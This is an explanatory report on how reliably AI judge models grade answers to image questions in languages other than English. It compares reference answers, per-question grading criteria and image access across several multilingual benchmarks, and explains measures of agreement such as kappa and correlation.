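# Can a judge model that sees the image and a reference answer grade correctness reliably outside English?

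## What the judge is given and what a reliable grade would be

Vision-language models are AI systems that take an image and text and reply in text. Developers compare them by asking each one the same questions and grading the replies. If the replies are free text rather than multiple choice, someone has to read every one, which is slow and expensive when there are thousands in several languages. Developers therefore often use another model to grade them. Researchers call that model the judge and the reply it grades the candidate answer.

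Most of the early evidence about judges comes from English. When the question and answer are in Czech or Telugu, a correct grade depends on how well the judge processes the language as well as the facts, and sometimes a photograph too. A judge that grades English answers well may not grade these answers as well.

### A question about a castle

*CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) collects questions that native speakers of Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian wrote about their own countries. Some of the questions are about photographs from Wikipedia. One Czech question, paired with a picture of a castle, is "Kdo nechal postavit známý český hrad na obrázku?" ("Who had the famous Czech castle in the picture built?"). The person who wrote the question gave the answer as "Karel IV.", or Charles IV, the fourteenth-century king of Bohemia. This is a reference answer, meaning an answer that people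 accept as correct and that the judge compares with the candidate answer.

The question does not name the castle, so a system has to recognise the building and then recall who founded it. The three candidate answers below are invented for illustration, and so is their assumption that the photograph shows the castle in summer.

| Candidate answer | In English | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer: "Nechal ho postavit Karel IV." | Charles IV had it built. | None |
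| Wrong-king answer: "Tento slavný hrad nechal ve 13. století postavit král Přemysl Otakar II., jeden z nejmocnějších panovníků své doby." | King Přemysl Otakar II, one of the most powerful rulers of his time, had this famous castle built in the 13th century. | Fluent, but names the wrong king |
| Snow answer: "Hrad na obrázku nechal postavit Karel IV. Fotografie ho zachycuje v zimě pod sněhem." | Charles IV had the castle in the picture built. The photograph shows it in winter under snow. | Right king, false claim about the picture |

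A judge with the reference answer and no image can reject the wrong king by comparing two names, but it cannot catch the error about snow because "Karel IV." contains no information about the season. A judge with the image and no reference answer can check for snow, but it must identify the castle and its founder from its own knowledge, which is what the question was meant to test in the system being graded.

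Human raters also need a rule for the snow answer. Libovický and colleagues' raters marked correctness and truthfulness separately. An answer with a minor invented detail still counted as correct if the detail did not substantially change the overall meaning, but it counted as truthful only if all of it was true. The snow answer would probably count as correct but would certainly not count as truthful. Any figure for a judge's accuracy therefore depends on which standard the human raters used.

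### What goes into the prompt, and in which languages

A full judge prompt contains an image, a question, a candidate answer, a reference answer and a scoring guide, but many set-ups omit at least one of these. Libovický and colleagues, for example, used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, as a text-only judge. It received the question, the candidate answer and the reference answer, but not the image, with English instructions to reply "Yes" or "No".

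The judge's scoring guide can be a set of grading criteria or a rubric. Grading criteria are written for one question and list what an answer must contain and how many points each part earns. For the castle question, they might give two points for naming Charles IV and one for making no false claim about the photograph. A rubric lists general qualities, such as correctness, coherence, detail and fluency, that the judge scores for every question. The judge can score these qualities together or separately. *VLURes* (2025), a benchmark that includes low-resource languages (those with little text available for training models), uses one prompt to have Gemini 1.5 Pro rate accuracy, helpfulness and linguistic quality together, from 0 to 100. *VELA* (2025), which concerns long image captions, uses a separate prompt for each quality, and its relevance prompt instructs the judge to ignore fluency.

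Those are examples of pointwise grading, in which the judge scores one answer by itself. In pairwise grading it chooses the better of two.

The texts involved in grading can each be in a different language. The castle question is in Czech. Its reference answer is "Karel IV.", or "Charles IV" in the dataset's English translation. A system might reply in Czech or switch to English. The instructions are commonly in English, and the explanation that many judges write alongside a score may be in either language. Even with only two languages, these five texts (question, reference, candidate answer, instructions, explanation) can be combined in 32 ways. In this report, the answer language is the language of the candidate answer, and the instruction language is the language of the judge's instructions.

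Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, wrote their instructions in English and inserted the name of the answer language. The *VLURes* prompt works the same way. When languages are mixed like this, the judge also has to recognise that Karel, Charles, the Slovak Karol and the Ukrainian Карл are the same king. A rubric can also be unintentionally specific to one language. The top fluency score in *VELA* is for a caption that "reads naturally as proper English sentences", which rules out every Czech answer if the judge takes it literally.

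### From several scores to one

If the judge scores several qualities, developers usually want a single number at the end. The weighted score is the sum of the rubric scores, each multiplied by a fixed weight:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Here s₁ might be the score for correctness on a scale from 1 to 5, and w₁ the share of the total that correctness contributes. Suppose a judge gives the castle answers the following scores, which are also invented.

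| Candidate answer | Correctness | Coherence | Detail | Fluency | S, all weights 0.25 | S, correctness 0.7, others 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Wrong-king answer | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Snow answer | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

With equal weights, the answer that names the wrong king ties with the one that names the right king. Giving correctness more weight separates them, but the snow answer ranks first under both sets of weights because the judge gave it points for the detail in its false sentence and took none off for the error.

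### Accurate, repeatable, or the same in every language

Reliability can mean accuracy, which is how closely the judge's grades match those of human raters. It can also mean repeat consistency, which is how close the judge's scores are when it grades the same answer more than once, or cross-language consistency, which is how often it gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages.

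Consistent verdicts can all be wrong, as Fu and Liu note about their own measure. A judge that accepts every answer would give the same verdicts on the castle answers if it were run again or if the answers were translated into English, and it would accept the wrong answer, Přemysl Otakar II, each time.

A judge can give nearly the same scores every time and still disagree with people, so repeating its grades is no substitute for checking them against human ones. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small text-only judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times, with a rubric but no reference answer. LLaMA gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet the correlation with the average score of nine human raters was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen, where 1 is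 a perfect match, and LLaMA scored answers 23 points higher than the raters on average. The raters agreed with one another almost perfectly, so disagreement among them does not explain the gap. Both judges were small and were grading the output of a very weak model, and larger judges may well do better.

A judge can also be right on average but unreliable on any single occasion, as when it gives an answer 2 on one run and 4 on the next, and people give it 3. Fixing the software settings may not prevent this. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran GPT-4o mini with a fixed seed and at temperature zero, the setting that should remove randomness from a model's choice of words, and the grades still varied between runs. Consistency between runs also depends on the quality being scored. On news summaries, *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were highly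 repeatable for coherence and very unrepeatable for fluency. A weighted score combines these more and less repeatable grades.

A judge that is highly accurate in every language must also be highly consistent across them. If it errs on 5% of Czech answers and on 5% of their English translations, its yes-or-no verdicts can differ between the languages on at most 10% of them. High accuracy in English alone guarantees nothing about Czech. At middling accuracy, consistency can vary widely. A judge that is right 70% of the time in both languages might give conflicting verdicts on 60% of the answers or on none. Consistency tests are popular because they need no human raters. They can show that a judge is unreliable, but passing them doesn't show that it is accurate.

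### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of answers on which the judge and a human rater give the same verdict. This measure overstates a judge's reliability when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose human raters accept 15 of 100 answers to hard picture questions. A judge that rejects all 100 without reading them would still agree with the raters 85% of the time.

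Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In the formula, pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the judge that rejects everything, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.85, so kappa is 0. Suppose another judge accepts 15 answers, the same number as the raters, and 10 of those are answers the raters accepted. The judge and the raters agree on those 10 and on 80 rejections, so pₒ is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.745, so kappa is about 0.61.

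Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to more. In Fleiss' kappa, pₒ is the average agreement over all pairs of raters, and pₑ comes from the pooled proportions of the verdicts. Fu and Liu use Fleiss' kappa to measure cross-language consistency, treating the judge's verdicts in each language as a separate rater's.

Kappa's correction for chance can mislead when nearly all verdicts are the same. In one of Fu and Liu's tests, text-only judges read a passage, a question and an answer in each of 11 languages, and every answer was correct. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67% of them, but its Fleiss' kappa was only 0.14. Those two numbers imply a chance agreement of about 95% and an observed agreement of about 96%. GPT-4o had a higher kappa of 0.37 and accepted 92.04%, which implies an observed agreement of about 91%. GPT-3.5's verdicts therefore differed between languages less often,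 despite its lower kappa. A low kappa suggests that a judge's few rejections fall on different answers in different languages, but it does not by itself mean that the verdicts change often, so raw agreement should be reported with it.

For scores on a scale, researchers more often report a correlation. Pearson's measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's measure only how similarly the two sets rank the answers. All three ignore a constant error, so a judge that scores every answer exactly one point higher than the raters do still correlates perfectly with them. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.801).

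Agreement with people can be measured at the answer level, on single answers, or at the system level, on the ranking of whole systems after averaging over many answers. System-level agreement is usually much higher. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges compared pairs of answers from nine systems in 4,000 contests on which people had also voted. On single contests the median kappa was 0.217, which is poor. But two of the judges ranked the nine systems almost as the voters did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.889. Tau is the number of pairs of systems in the same order as in the human ranking, minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so 0.889 means that two pairs were reversed. Two other judges had a tau of 0.667, or six reversed pairs, and one had 0.167, or fifteen.

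The results differ because random errors cancel in an average. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) shows the same effect in judge and human ratings of traits in the models' replies. The correlation between judges and people on single replies ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, and rose substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings by model. Libovický and colleagues also report closer agreement on systems than on single answers in the Slavic languages they studied.

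Averaging does not remove errors that are all in the same direction. A judge that consistently marks Czech answers too low might still rank ten systems correctly in Czech, while making every one of them look worse in Czech than in English. A short ranking also can't show whether a judge's errors are consistent or random. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, purely random errors could have produced the tau of any of the five judges. A system-level figure also can't tell a developer whether a particular answer is right.

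### From text judges to image-seeing judges

Language models became more widely used as judges in 2023, after a study by Zheng and colleagues. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises the study as finding that strong text judges matched human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time. That figure is raw agreement, not corrected for chance. To grade answers about images, developers could have another model write a description of the image for the text judge, but mistakes in the description could carry over into the grade.

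In 2024 two groups tested judges that saw the image. In one of the studies, *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) took 4,414 pairs of images and instructions from 14 datasets, ranging from photographs to charts and mathematics, and collected about 17,000 answers from six models. Six of the authors graded the answers by hand. The judges had no reference answers. OpenAI's GPT-4V did best, but its scores from 1 to 5 correlated with the human scores at only 0.490. Google's Gemini, which gave nearly everything a score around 4, reached 0.304. GPT-4V did better when choosing between two answers, picking the same winner as the human raters in 77.3% of cases when ties were left out and matching them in 63.6% when ties counted. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test six times, GPT-4V gave the same score in more than half of the runs for 61.1% of the answers, and Gemini did so for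 5.4%.

On a sample of about 600 answers judged without the image, GPT-4V's scores had a correlation of 0.299 with the human scores when it had no description of the image, and 0.435 when it had a detailed one. But GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Llama 2 all did worse with the description than without it.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a judge for this purpose in *PROMETHEUS-VISION*. They had GPT-4V write 150,000 graded answers to questions about 5,000 images, then trained the open model LLaVA-1.5 on them. Each answer came with written feedback, a reference answer and a scoring guide specific to the image, which is closer to grading criteria than to a general rubric. The trained judge takes the image, question, candidate answer, reference answer and scoring guide, and writes feedback before giving a score from 1 to 5.

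Lee and colleagues' introduction reports a correlation of 0.786 between their judge and human raters on LLaVA-Bench, one of three test sets. Their results section, however, gives 0.639 for that comparison, and their table lists 0.786 as the correlation with GPT-4V, so the introduction appears to have swapped the two. The lower figure is safer to quote, though it is based on only 15 questions. The judge learned from GPT-4V, which partly explains their agreement. On a test set with more charts and graphs, the judge did worse than both GPT-4V and GPT-4 working from a caption.

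Both groups tested their judges in English. Lee and colleagues recruited nine raters proficient in English. Chen and colleagues drew mainly on English-language datasets such as MS COCO and reported results by dataset, not by language.

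## The view that a reference answer makes the judge dependable

A reference answer makes the judge's task easier. For the castle question, the judge only has to decide whether "Nechal ho postavit Karel IV." and "Karel IV." name the same man. That requires some Czech, but not the image or any knowledge of Czech castles, because the person who wrote the reference answer has already looked at the image and checked the fact.

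The argument is stronger outside English, where models often know less about the subject. Libovický and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, correctly answered 46.5% of the Czech picture questions in *CUS-QA*, 44.2% of the Slovak ones and 37.2% of the Ukrainian ones. A judge with the same knowledge would not know the answer to most of these questions. A reference answer would let it compare two short texts instead, which is a much more familiar task for a language model.

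### Regional questions in Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian

*CUS-QA* provides the best evidence for this view, because its judges graded answers about pictures in three languages other than English without seeing the pictures. Students who had grown up in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine wrote the questions and reference answers, using Wikipedia to find facts that at least ten thousand people in their country would know and almost nobody elsewhere would. The research team checked every item, corrected 8% and discarded 22%, which left 2,807 text questions and 1,097 picture questions. Most of the reference answers are short noun phrases, such as the name of a singer, a cave or a metro station.

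Five vision-language models answered the picture questions. For part of the dataset, two native speakers independently rated every answer for correctness, truthfulness, relevance (whether it contained what the question asked for and nothing else) and coherence (whether it was grammatical and in the right language). An answer counted as correct only if both raters accepted it. Averaged over all languages and both kinds of question, the kappa between raters was 0.84 for correctness, 0.86 for truthfulness, 0.70 for relevance and 0.80 for coherence.

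The researchers then compared these ratings with the verdicts of two text-only judges, Llama 3.3 70B and M-Prometheus, a model trained to grade in several languages. The prompt describes the task as judging a trivia game. On single answers to picture questions, the correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.807 for Llama and 0.699 for M-Prometheus. It was 0.409 for a simple measure of how many character sequences the candidate answer shares with the reference answer. All three figures are averages that include English translations of the questions. The table below shows Llama's results on picture questions in the local languages alone. The last four columns are out of 100 answers, averaged over the five systems and rounded.

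| Answer language | Kappa between the two raters | Correlation of judge with raters | Judge and raters accept | Only raters accept | Only judge accepts | Judge and raters reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.65 | 0.807 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 90 |
| Slovak | 0.90 | 0.802 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 86 |
| Ukrainian | 0.91 | 0.805 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 82 |

These counts imply a kappa of roughly 0.8 between judge and raters in each language, far better than image-seeing judges did without a reference in Chen and colleagues' English study. The judge also did no worse outside English. On picture questions in English, its correlation with the raters was 0.760 for questions about Czechia, 0.856 for Slovakia and 0.810 for Ukraine. On text questions, it did better in the local languages (0.867 to 0.893) than in English (0.671 to 0.714), mainly because it wrongly accepted 7 to 9 in every 100 English answers, against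 2 or 3 in the local languages.

In the local languages, the correlation is about 0.88 for text questions and about 0.80 for picture questions. The overall averages hide this gap because the low English results pull down the average for text. The missing image may be one cause. Another may be that so few answers to picture questions were right, since the same number of errors then lowers the correlation more.

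The human ratings are also less reliable in Czech than in the other two languages. If both raters accepted answers at the same rate, a kappa of 0.65 would mean that they disagreed on about 7 answers in every 100, almost as many as the 8 they both accepted. *CUS-QA* counts the disputed answers as wrong, so when the judge accepts a Czech answer that was counted as wrong, one of the two raters may have accepted it too.

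A larger problem is that many of the answers were easy to reject. The systems were weak, and when a picture showed a Czech or Slovak public figure they often refused to name the person, which any judge can mark as wrong. But the judge also rejected roughly a quarter of the Slovak and Ukrainian answers that the raters accepted, which lowers the systems' measured accuracy. The raters marked Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the best of the five systems, right on 23.7% of the Slovak picture questions and 29.9% of the Ukrainian ones, while the judge marked it right on 18.6% and 26.0%. In Czech both figures were 14.6%, but only because the judge wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected.

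If the judge wrongly rejects the same share of every system's right answers, it underestimates the accuracy of better systems by more. If it rejected a quarter of the right answers from a system that is right half the time, that system's accuracy would appear 12.5 percentage points too low. Libovický and colleagues used the same judge to grade GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but no one had rated those systems' answers by hand, so nobody knows whether the judge is as accurate on them as on the answers of the five weak systems.

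On picture questions, Llama ranked the systems in exactly the same order as the raters in all three countries, in both the local language and English. This agreement is closer than for grades on single answers, but it is weaker evidence that the judge is reliable. Each ranking covers only five systems, and they differed widely in quality, which made them easier to rank than similar systems would be. In Czech, for example, the raters accepted 0.9% of the answers from the worst system, Maya, and 14.6% of those from Llama 4 Scout.

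Libovický and colleagues also noticed that the judge tended to make mistakes on the same questions whichever system had answered them. It repeatedly misgraded answers to questions about the singer Karel Gott, the football club Baník Ostrava and the Estates Theatre in Prague, but the researchers found no pattern that explained why. These errors may matter little when developers compare systems on the same test, but grading more systems on those questions would not average the errors out.

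### Medical questions with several references

A patient's question can have many good answers, unlike a question about who founded a castle. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) studied how well judges grade free-text medical answers in English and Chinese. Two of its datasets pair a patient's question with photographs, one of skin conditions and one of wounds, and the others contain only text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the open model Qwen-VL-Chat wrote most of the candidate answers, and experts made 16,041 judgements in total.

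Two practising doctors rated each answer to the English picture questions 0, 0.5 or 1 on several qualities, including factual accuracy and overall quality. They could see the reference answers but were free to disagree with them. In Chinese, one person with medical school training but no residency rated whether each answer was factually consistent with the references. The Chinese ratings therefore measure whether an answer matches other doctors' answers rather than whether it is good, which gives an advantage to a judge that only compares texts.

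The judges still did much worse than on *CUS-QA*. With references, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 reached average correlations with the experts of 0.34 to 0.41 on the English picture questions and 0.31 to 0.39 on the Chinese ones. (Each average combines Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations.) Their prompts included the patient's question, the references and the candidate answer, but had no place for the photographs. Prometheus 2, a small model trained as a judge, scored only 0.14 and 0.20 in English and 0.14 and 0.08 in Chinese. The three large judges correlated about as well with the human ratings in Chinese as in English, but this does not rule out an effect of language, because the ratings measure different things.

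Yim and colleagues then varied the number of references from three to none. When they gave the judge no reference, they showed it the photographs instead.

| References given | GPT-4o, skin | Gemini 1.5 Pro, skin | GPT-4o, wounds | Gemini 1.5 Pro, wounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.380 | 0.414 | 0.383 | 0.371 |
| Two | 0.390 | 0.458 | 0.354 | 0.293 |
| One | 0.422 | 0.443 | 0.316 | 0.248 |
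| None, with photographs | 0.184 | 0.138 | 0.242 | 0.193 |

Replacing the last reference with the photographs cut the correlation by more than half on skin conditions and by about a fifth on wounds, so a doctor's written answer helped these judges more than the photographs did. This supports the view that a reference answer makes the judge dependable, but the comparison seems to cover English only, because its figures for three references match the main English results. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also date from 2024, and later models may make better use of photographs.

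Extra references helped with wounds but not consistently with skin conditions, where GPT-4o did best with just one. Yim and colleagues suggest this is because the skin references vary so much. Doctors gave different answers to some questions, and a judge that sees three diagnoses has to decide whether matching any one of them is enough. The Chinese prompt settles this because it calls for consistency with at least one reference, while the English prompt only allows the judge to use the references for evaluation.

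### When there are several right answers

Comparing a candidate answer with a reference shows whether the two agree, but this establishes whether the candidate is correct only if the question has a single right answer. *CUS-QA* includes the Slovak question "Čo je na obrázku?" ("What is in the picture?"), with the reference answer "Bryndzové halušky", a dish of potato dumplings with sheep's cheese. The answer "a plate of food with bacon on top" might also describe the photograph accurately, but the reference can't show whether it does.

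Yim and colleagues measured how a judge scores acceptable answers that differ from the references. For each wound question, they had GPT-4o grade one doctor's answer against the other doctors' answers. Doctors found 97.5% of one another's answers acceptable, but GPT-4o gave these answers an average score of only 0.55 out of 1 in English and 0.66 in Chinese. It scored its own answers higher in both languages, at 0.61 and 0.78, whereas human experts gave GPT-4o's answers 0.86 and 0.66, lower than they rated the doctors' answers. GPT-4o may favour its own style of writing, and it compared its own answers with three references but the doctors' with only two. Even so, by scoring acceptable answers at 0.55 in English, it penalised doctors for differing from their colleagues.

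More references reduce this problem, but each one costs money, and more so when the writer has to be a dermatologist or a native speaker. Seeing the image could also help if the judge can recognize an answer that fits it but that the reference writer did not think of.

### When an answer is partly right

Another Slovak question in *CUS-QA* shows a building and has the reference answer "Nová budova Slovenského národného divadla" ("New building of the Slovak National Theatre"). The reference answer does not make clear whether a correct answer must distinguish the new building from the old one. If a system replies "the Slovak National Theatre", the judge has to say "Yes" or "No", and either is defensible. The photograph would not help, because the doubt is about how exact the answer must be.

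Judges in *MORQA* could give half marks but did not always agree on when to do so. In one published example, the candidate answer said a rash might be parapsoriasis and advised seeing a dermatologist, while most reference answers pointed to psoriasis. GPT-4o gave it 0 for being incomplete. Gemini, grading what appears to be the same answer, gave it 0.5 because the advice to see a specialist was right.

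*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of Korean legal questions, found that a text-only judge with official reference answers agreed with human raters 88.30% of the time. The judge often accepted generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as that of the Ministry of National Defense, while the human raters marked these down. It also wrongly rejected answers for being more specific than a concise reference. A reference answer alone doesn't show which details are required, but grading criteria can specify them in advance.

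### When the reference answer is wrong

If a reference answer names the wrong king, a judge that faithfully compares answers with it will reject every answer that names the right one. A judge can avoid this only by overruling the reference, and a judge that does so may also overrule correct references.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how often judges follow the reference they are given on English text questions. They replaced each correct reference with a wrong one, then had 13 judges grade two answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. The judges were supposed to accept whichever answer matched the reference they were given. Llama 3.3 70B, the judge used in *CUS-QA*, graded 96.0% of answers to science questions correctly with the original references. When the researchers replaced the references with random answers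 of the same type, this fell to 36.2%. Guessing would have given 50%, and a judge that relied only on its own knowledge would have scored close to zero.

Plausible replacements, such as the name of another famous goalkeeper, lowered grading accuracy less. Llama still graded 78.8% of the science answers correctly, and 96.9% of the answers in a set of mostly "who" questions. These results are a better guide to the effect of real mistakes in references, which are rarely absurd. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions with random replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, so the problem is much smaller with at least one newer model.

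Judges overruled the reference more often when the replacement was a famous person, and less often when the fact was one that changes quickly. Lee, Hwang and colleagues attribute both patterns to how strongly the judge already favors a different answer. If that is right, a judge should usually follow the reference on regional questions, because it has little knowledge of the subject. This makes it more dependable when the reference is right, but also less likely to catch a wrong reference. The checking in *CUS-QA* therefore contributed to its judge's performance, and the same judge would not do as well on a dataset with carelessly written references.

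Giving the judge the evidence behind the reference can also help catch mistakes in the reference. *Locomo-Plus* (2026), which tests memory of text conversations, describes a reference answer that gave the wrong day of the week. Two human graders marked a system's answer of "Saturday" as wrong. The judge, which had the conversation as well as the reference, marked it correct and pointed out the inconsistency. This is a single example, but an image could help in the same way when the reference is wrong about something visible. It would help little with other mistakes, such as naming the wrong king.

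### When a long answer goes beyond a short reference

Suppose the snow answer also said that the castle took nine years to build. The judge would then have three claims to check.

| Claim | Reference answer "Karel IV." | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Charles IV had the castle built | Confirms the claim | Helps to identify the castle, but not its founder |
| There is snow on the castle | No information | Shows that there is none |
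| The castle took nine years to build | No information | No information |

A text-only judge needs some rule for claims that the reference does not cover. If it ignores them, it accepts the false claim about snow. If it marks them down, it also penalises true details, as the judge in *Beyond Case Law* did. No wording of the prompt can solve this, because the question and reference answer are the same whether an answer falsely describes snow or correctly says that the photograph shows the castle in summer. A text-only judge has no good reason to grade those two answers differently and can only go by which season seems more likely. A judge that can see the photograph has the information it needs to tell them apart.

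This is the main argument for adding the image, and it applies to any answer that describes a picture. Developers could instead write longer references that mention the season, the weather and the surroundings. These would cover some likely errors, but a system can make far more claims about a photograph than a reference writer could anticipate.

*CUS-QA* hardly tests this weakness. It prompted the systems to give short answers, and they seldom added anything false. Raters judged Llama 4 Scout correct on 33 of the 226 Czech picture questions, and only two of those 33 answers failed on truthfulness. None of its correct answers in Slovak or Ukrainian did. The judge's high agreement with people therefore shows that a reference works well for short factual answers. Answers in *MORQA* are longer and agreement is about half as high, but medical questions are also harder to grade, so length alone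 may not explain the difference.

*MORQA* also does not show how a judge performs with both the references and the photographs, because Yim and colleagues removed the references when they added the photographs. Their results show only that the photographs were a poor replacement for the references. The judge that Lee, Kim and colleagues trained for *PROMETHEUS-VISION* received both an image and a reference, but only in English. For an answer such as "Karel IV.", the image may add very little. It matters more when answers are longer and describe more of the picture, and a short reference also covers less of such answers.

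## The view that the judge should not see the image

Kim and Jung (2025), in *KOFFVQA*, argue that showing a judge an image it does not need can do harm, because the judge cannot ignore it. They recommend writing exact grading criteria for every question and having a text-only judge apply them. *KOFFVQA* is a benchmark of 275 Korean questions about images, which range from everyday scenes to government tables and include some subjects that Korean speakers in particular would recognise.

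A judge that looks at the image may misperceive it, and one that compares the candidate answer with a reference may reject a right answer that the reference writer did not think of. With Kim and Jung's method, a person looks at the image once and writes down what a right answer must contain. The judge then only has to check whether the candidate answer contains it.

### How the criteria award points

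A completely correct answer in *KOFFVQA* earns 10 points. If the answer can only be right or wrong, a single criterion is worth all 10. If the question has several parts, each part has its own points, and harder parts earn more unless they are minor details. If an answer can be more or less exact, the annotator writes mutually exclusive criteria, and the most exact one earns the most points.

Suppose the castle question asked for the castle's name and its founder. Criteria written by these rules might look like this invented example.

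| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| The answer gives the name of the castle | 4 |
| The answer says that Charles IV founded it | 6 |
| The answer says only that a king of Bohemia founded it | 3 |

An answer that names the castle and credits "a Bohemian king" earns 7 points. A judge with only a reference answer would have to decide for itself how many points to give the vaguer statement, as with the Slovak National Theatre question in *CUS-QA*.

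The original castle question asks only who had the castle built, so it would have one criterion, worth 10 points, for naming Charles IV. The wrong-king answer would score 0, and the short answer would score 10. The snow answer would also score 10, because the criterion covers only the founder.

A separate program, langid, identifies the language of each answer instead of the judge. Any answer that is not in Korean scores zero unless it consists entirely of numbers and special characters. Kim and Jung reason that a system that replies in English to a Korean question has not done the task. Of the 47 systems they tested, many that excel in English answered simple questions in English or in incoherent Korean.

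This rule makes low scores harder to interpret, because a right answer in English scores the same as a wrong answer in Korean. The open model Ovis2-34B scored 64.3 out of 100, while the smaller Ovis2-8B scored 69.5. The published scores do not show whether the larger model misread the images more often or replied in the wrong language more often.

### Criteria or a reference, with and without the image

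To test their method, Kim and Jung randomly chose one system's answer to each of the 275 questions, leaving out answers that were not in Korean. GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) and Gemini 2.0 Flash graded every answer five times in each of four set-ups, which gave the judge either the criteria or a reference answer, with or without the image. A person had written the references as short answers meant to satisfy all the criteria. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, graded only in the two set-ups without the image.

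The table shows the standard deviation of each answer's five scores, averaged over all 275 answers. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a lower standard deviation means the scores were more consistent across repeats.

| What the judge received | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 0.398 | 0.171 | 0.127 |
| Criteria and image | not tested | 0.208 | 0.254 |
| Reference | 0.584 | 0.456 | 0.476 |
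| Reference and image | not tested | 0.452 | 0.426 |

A judge that gives an answer 10 points four times and 0 once has a standard deviation of 4 for that answer. If all the variation came from splits like this, GPT-4o with the criteria would have scored about 12 of the 275 answers inconsistently without the image and 14 with it. For Gemini, the figures would be about 9 without the image and 17 with it. With a reference and no image, each judge would have scored more than 30 answers inconsistently.

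Criteria therefore improved consistency much more than withholding the image did. They more than halved GPT-4o's variation whether or not it saw the image. This is the experiment's best-supported result.

Kim and Jung also graded the answers by hand, using the criteria, and compared the judges' scores with their own. GPT-4o was correct 95.8% of the time without the image and 92.9% with it, and Gemini 93.0% and 91.8%. Gemma, the small judge, was correct 89.3% of the time without the image, which is less often than either larger judge with it.

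Kim and Jung nevertheless used Gemma for their main ranking, because anyone can run it and reproduce the results. The top five systems scored between 78.9 and 82.0, close enough that Gemma, which misgrades about one answer in nine, could put them in the wrong order if its errors favoured some systems over others.

### The green door

In one published example, the image misled the judge. A system had answered a question about a photograph with several doors, and its answer met both criteria. GPT-4o gave the answer 10 points when it had only the criteria. When it also had the photograph, it misidentified the blue middle door as green and marked the answer as failing the first criterion. Kim and Jung found a similar pattern in many other answers that the same judge graded correctly only without the image.

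They also examined the errors that the judges made without the image, and sorted them by cause.

| Cause of the error | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The judge overruled the criteria | 5 | 7 |
| The criteria were ambiguous | 2 | 2 |
| No apparent reason | 4 | 8 |

In 12 of these 28 errors, a judge that saw no image overruled the criteria. Kim and Jung, discussing the green door, write that a judge without the image has no reason to grade on anything except the criteria. Withholding the image removes one cause of overruling, but a judge can also overrule a criterion because of what it believes or how it thinks the question should be graded. Kim and Jung suggest training judges to make fewer such errors.

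They did not count the causes of errors made with the image in the same way. The green door example shows that misperception happens, but nobody knows how many of the additional errors it caused.

### How strong the evidence is

The accuracy gaps are small. GPT-4o's 2.9 percentage points amount to about eight answers out of 275, and Gemini's 1.2 points to about three. (None of the percentages corresponds to a whole number of answers, so they are probably averages over the five runs.)

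Kim and Jung do not report how many grades changed in each direction, so it is unclear whether chance could explain a gap of eight. If the image made eight correct grades wrong and corrected none, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If it made 14 correct grades wrong and corrected 6, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Gemini's gap is too small to show anything by itself. Even if all three changes were for the worse, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

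The experiment also favoured the text-only judge. While building the benchmark, Kim and Jung repeatedly looked for questions that their judge graded badly, then rewrote the criteria or dropped the question, until they had the final 275. The judge presumably graded without the image at this stage, as it does in the benchmark. The criteria were therefore adjusted to suit a text-only judge, and its accuracy would probably be lower on questions that had not gone through this process.

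A more basic limitation is that the image had almost no chance to help. Under the prompt, the judges had to grade by the criteria alone, whatever the image showed, and the human scores came from the same criteria. If a judge had used the castle photograph to mark down the snow answer for its false claim, Kim and Jung would have counted that as an error. Their accuracy figures measure how faithfully a judge applies the criteria, which shows how well it grades correctness only if the criteria cover everything that matters.

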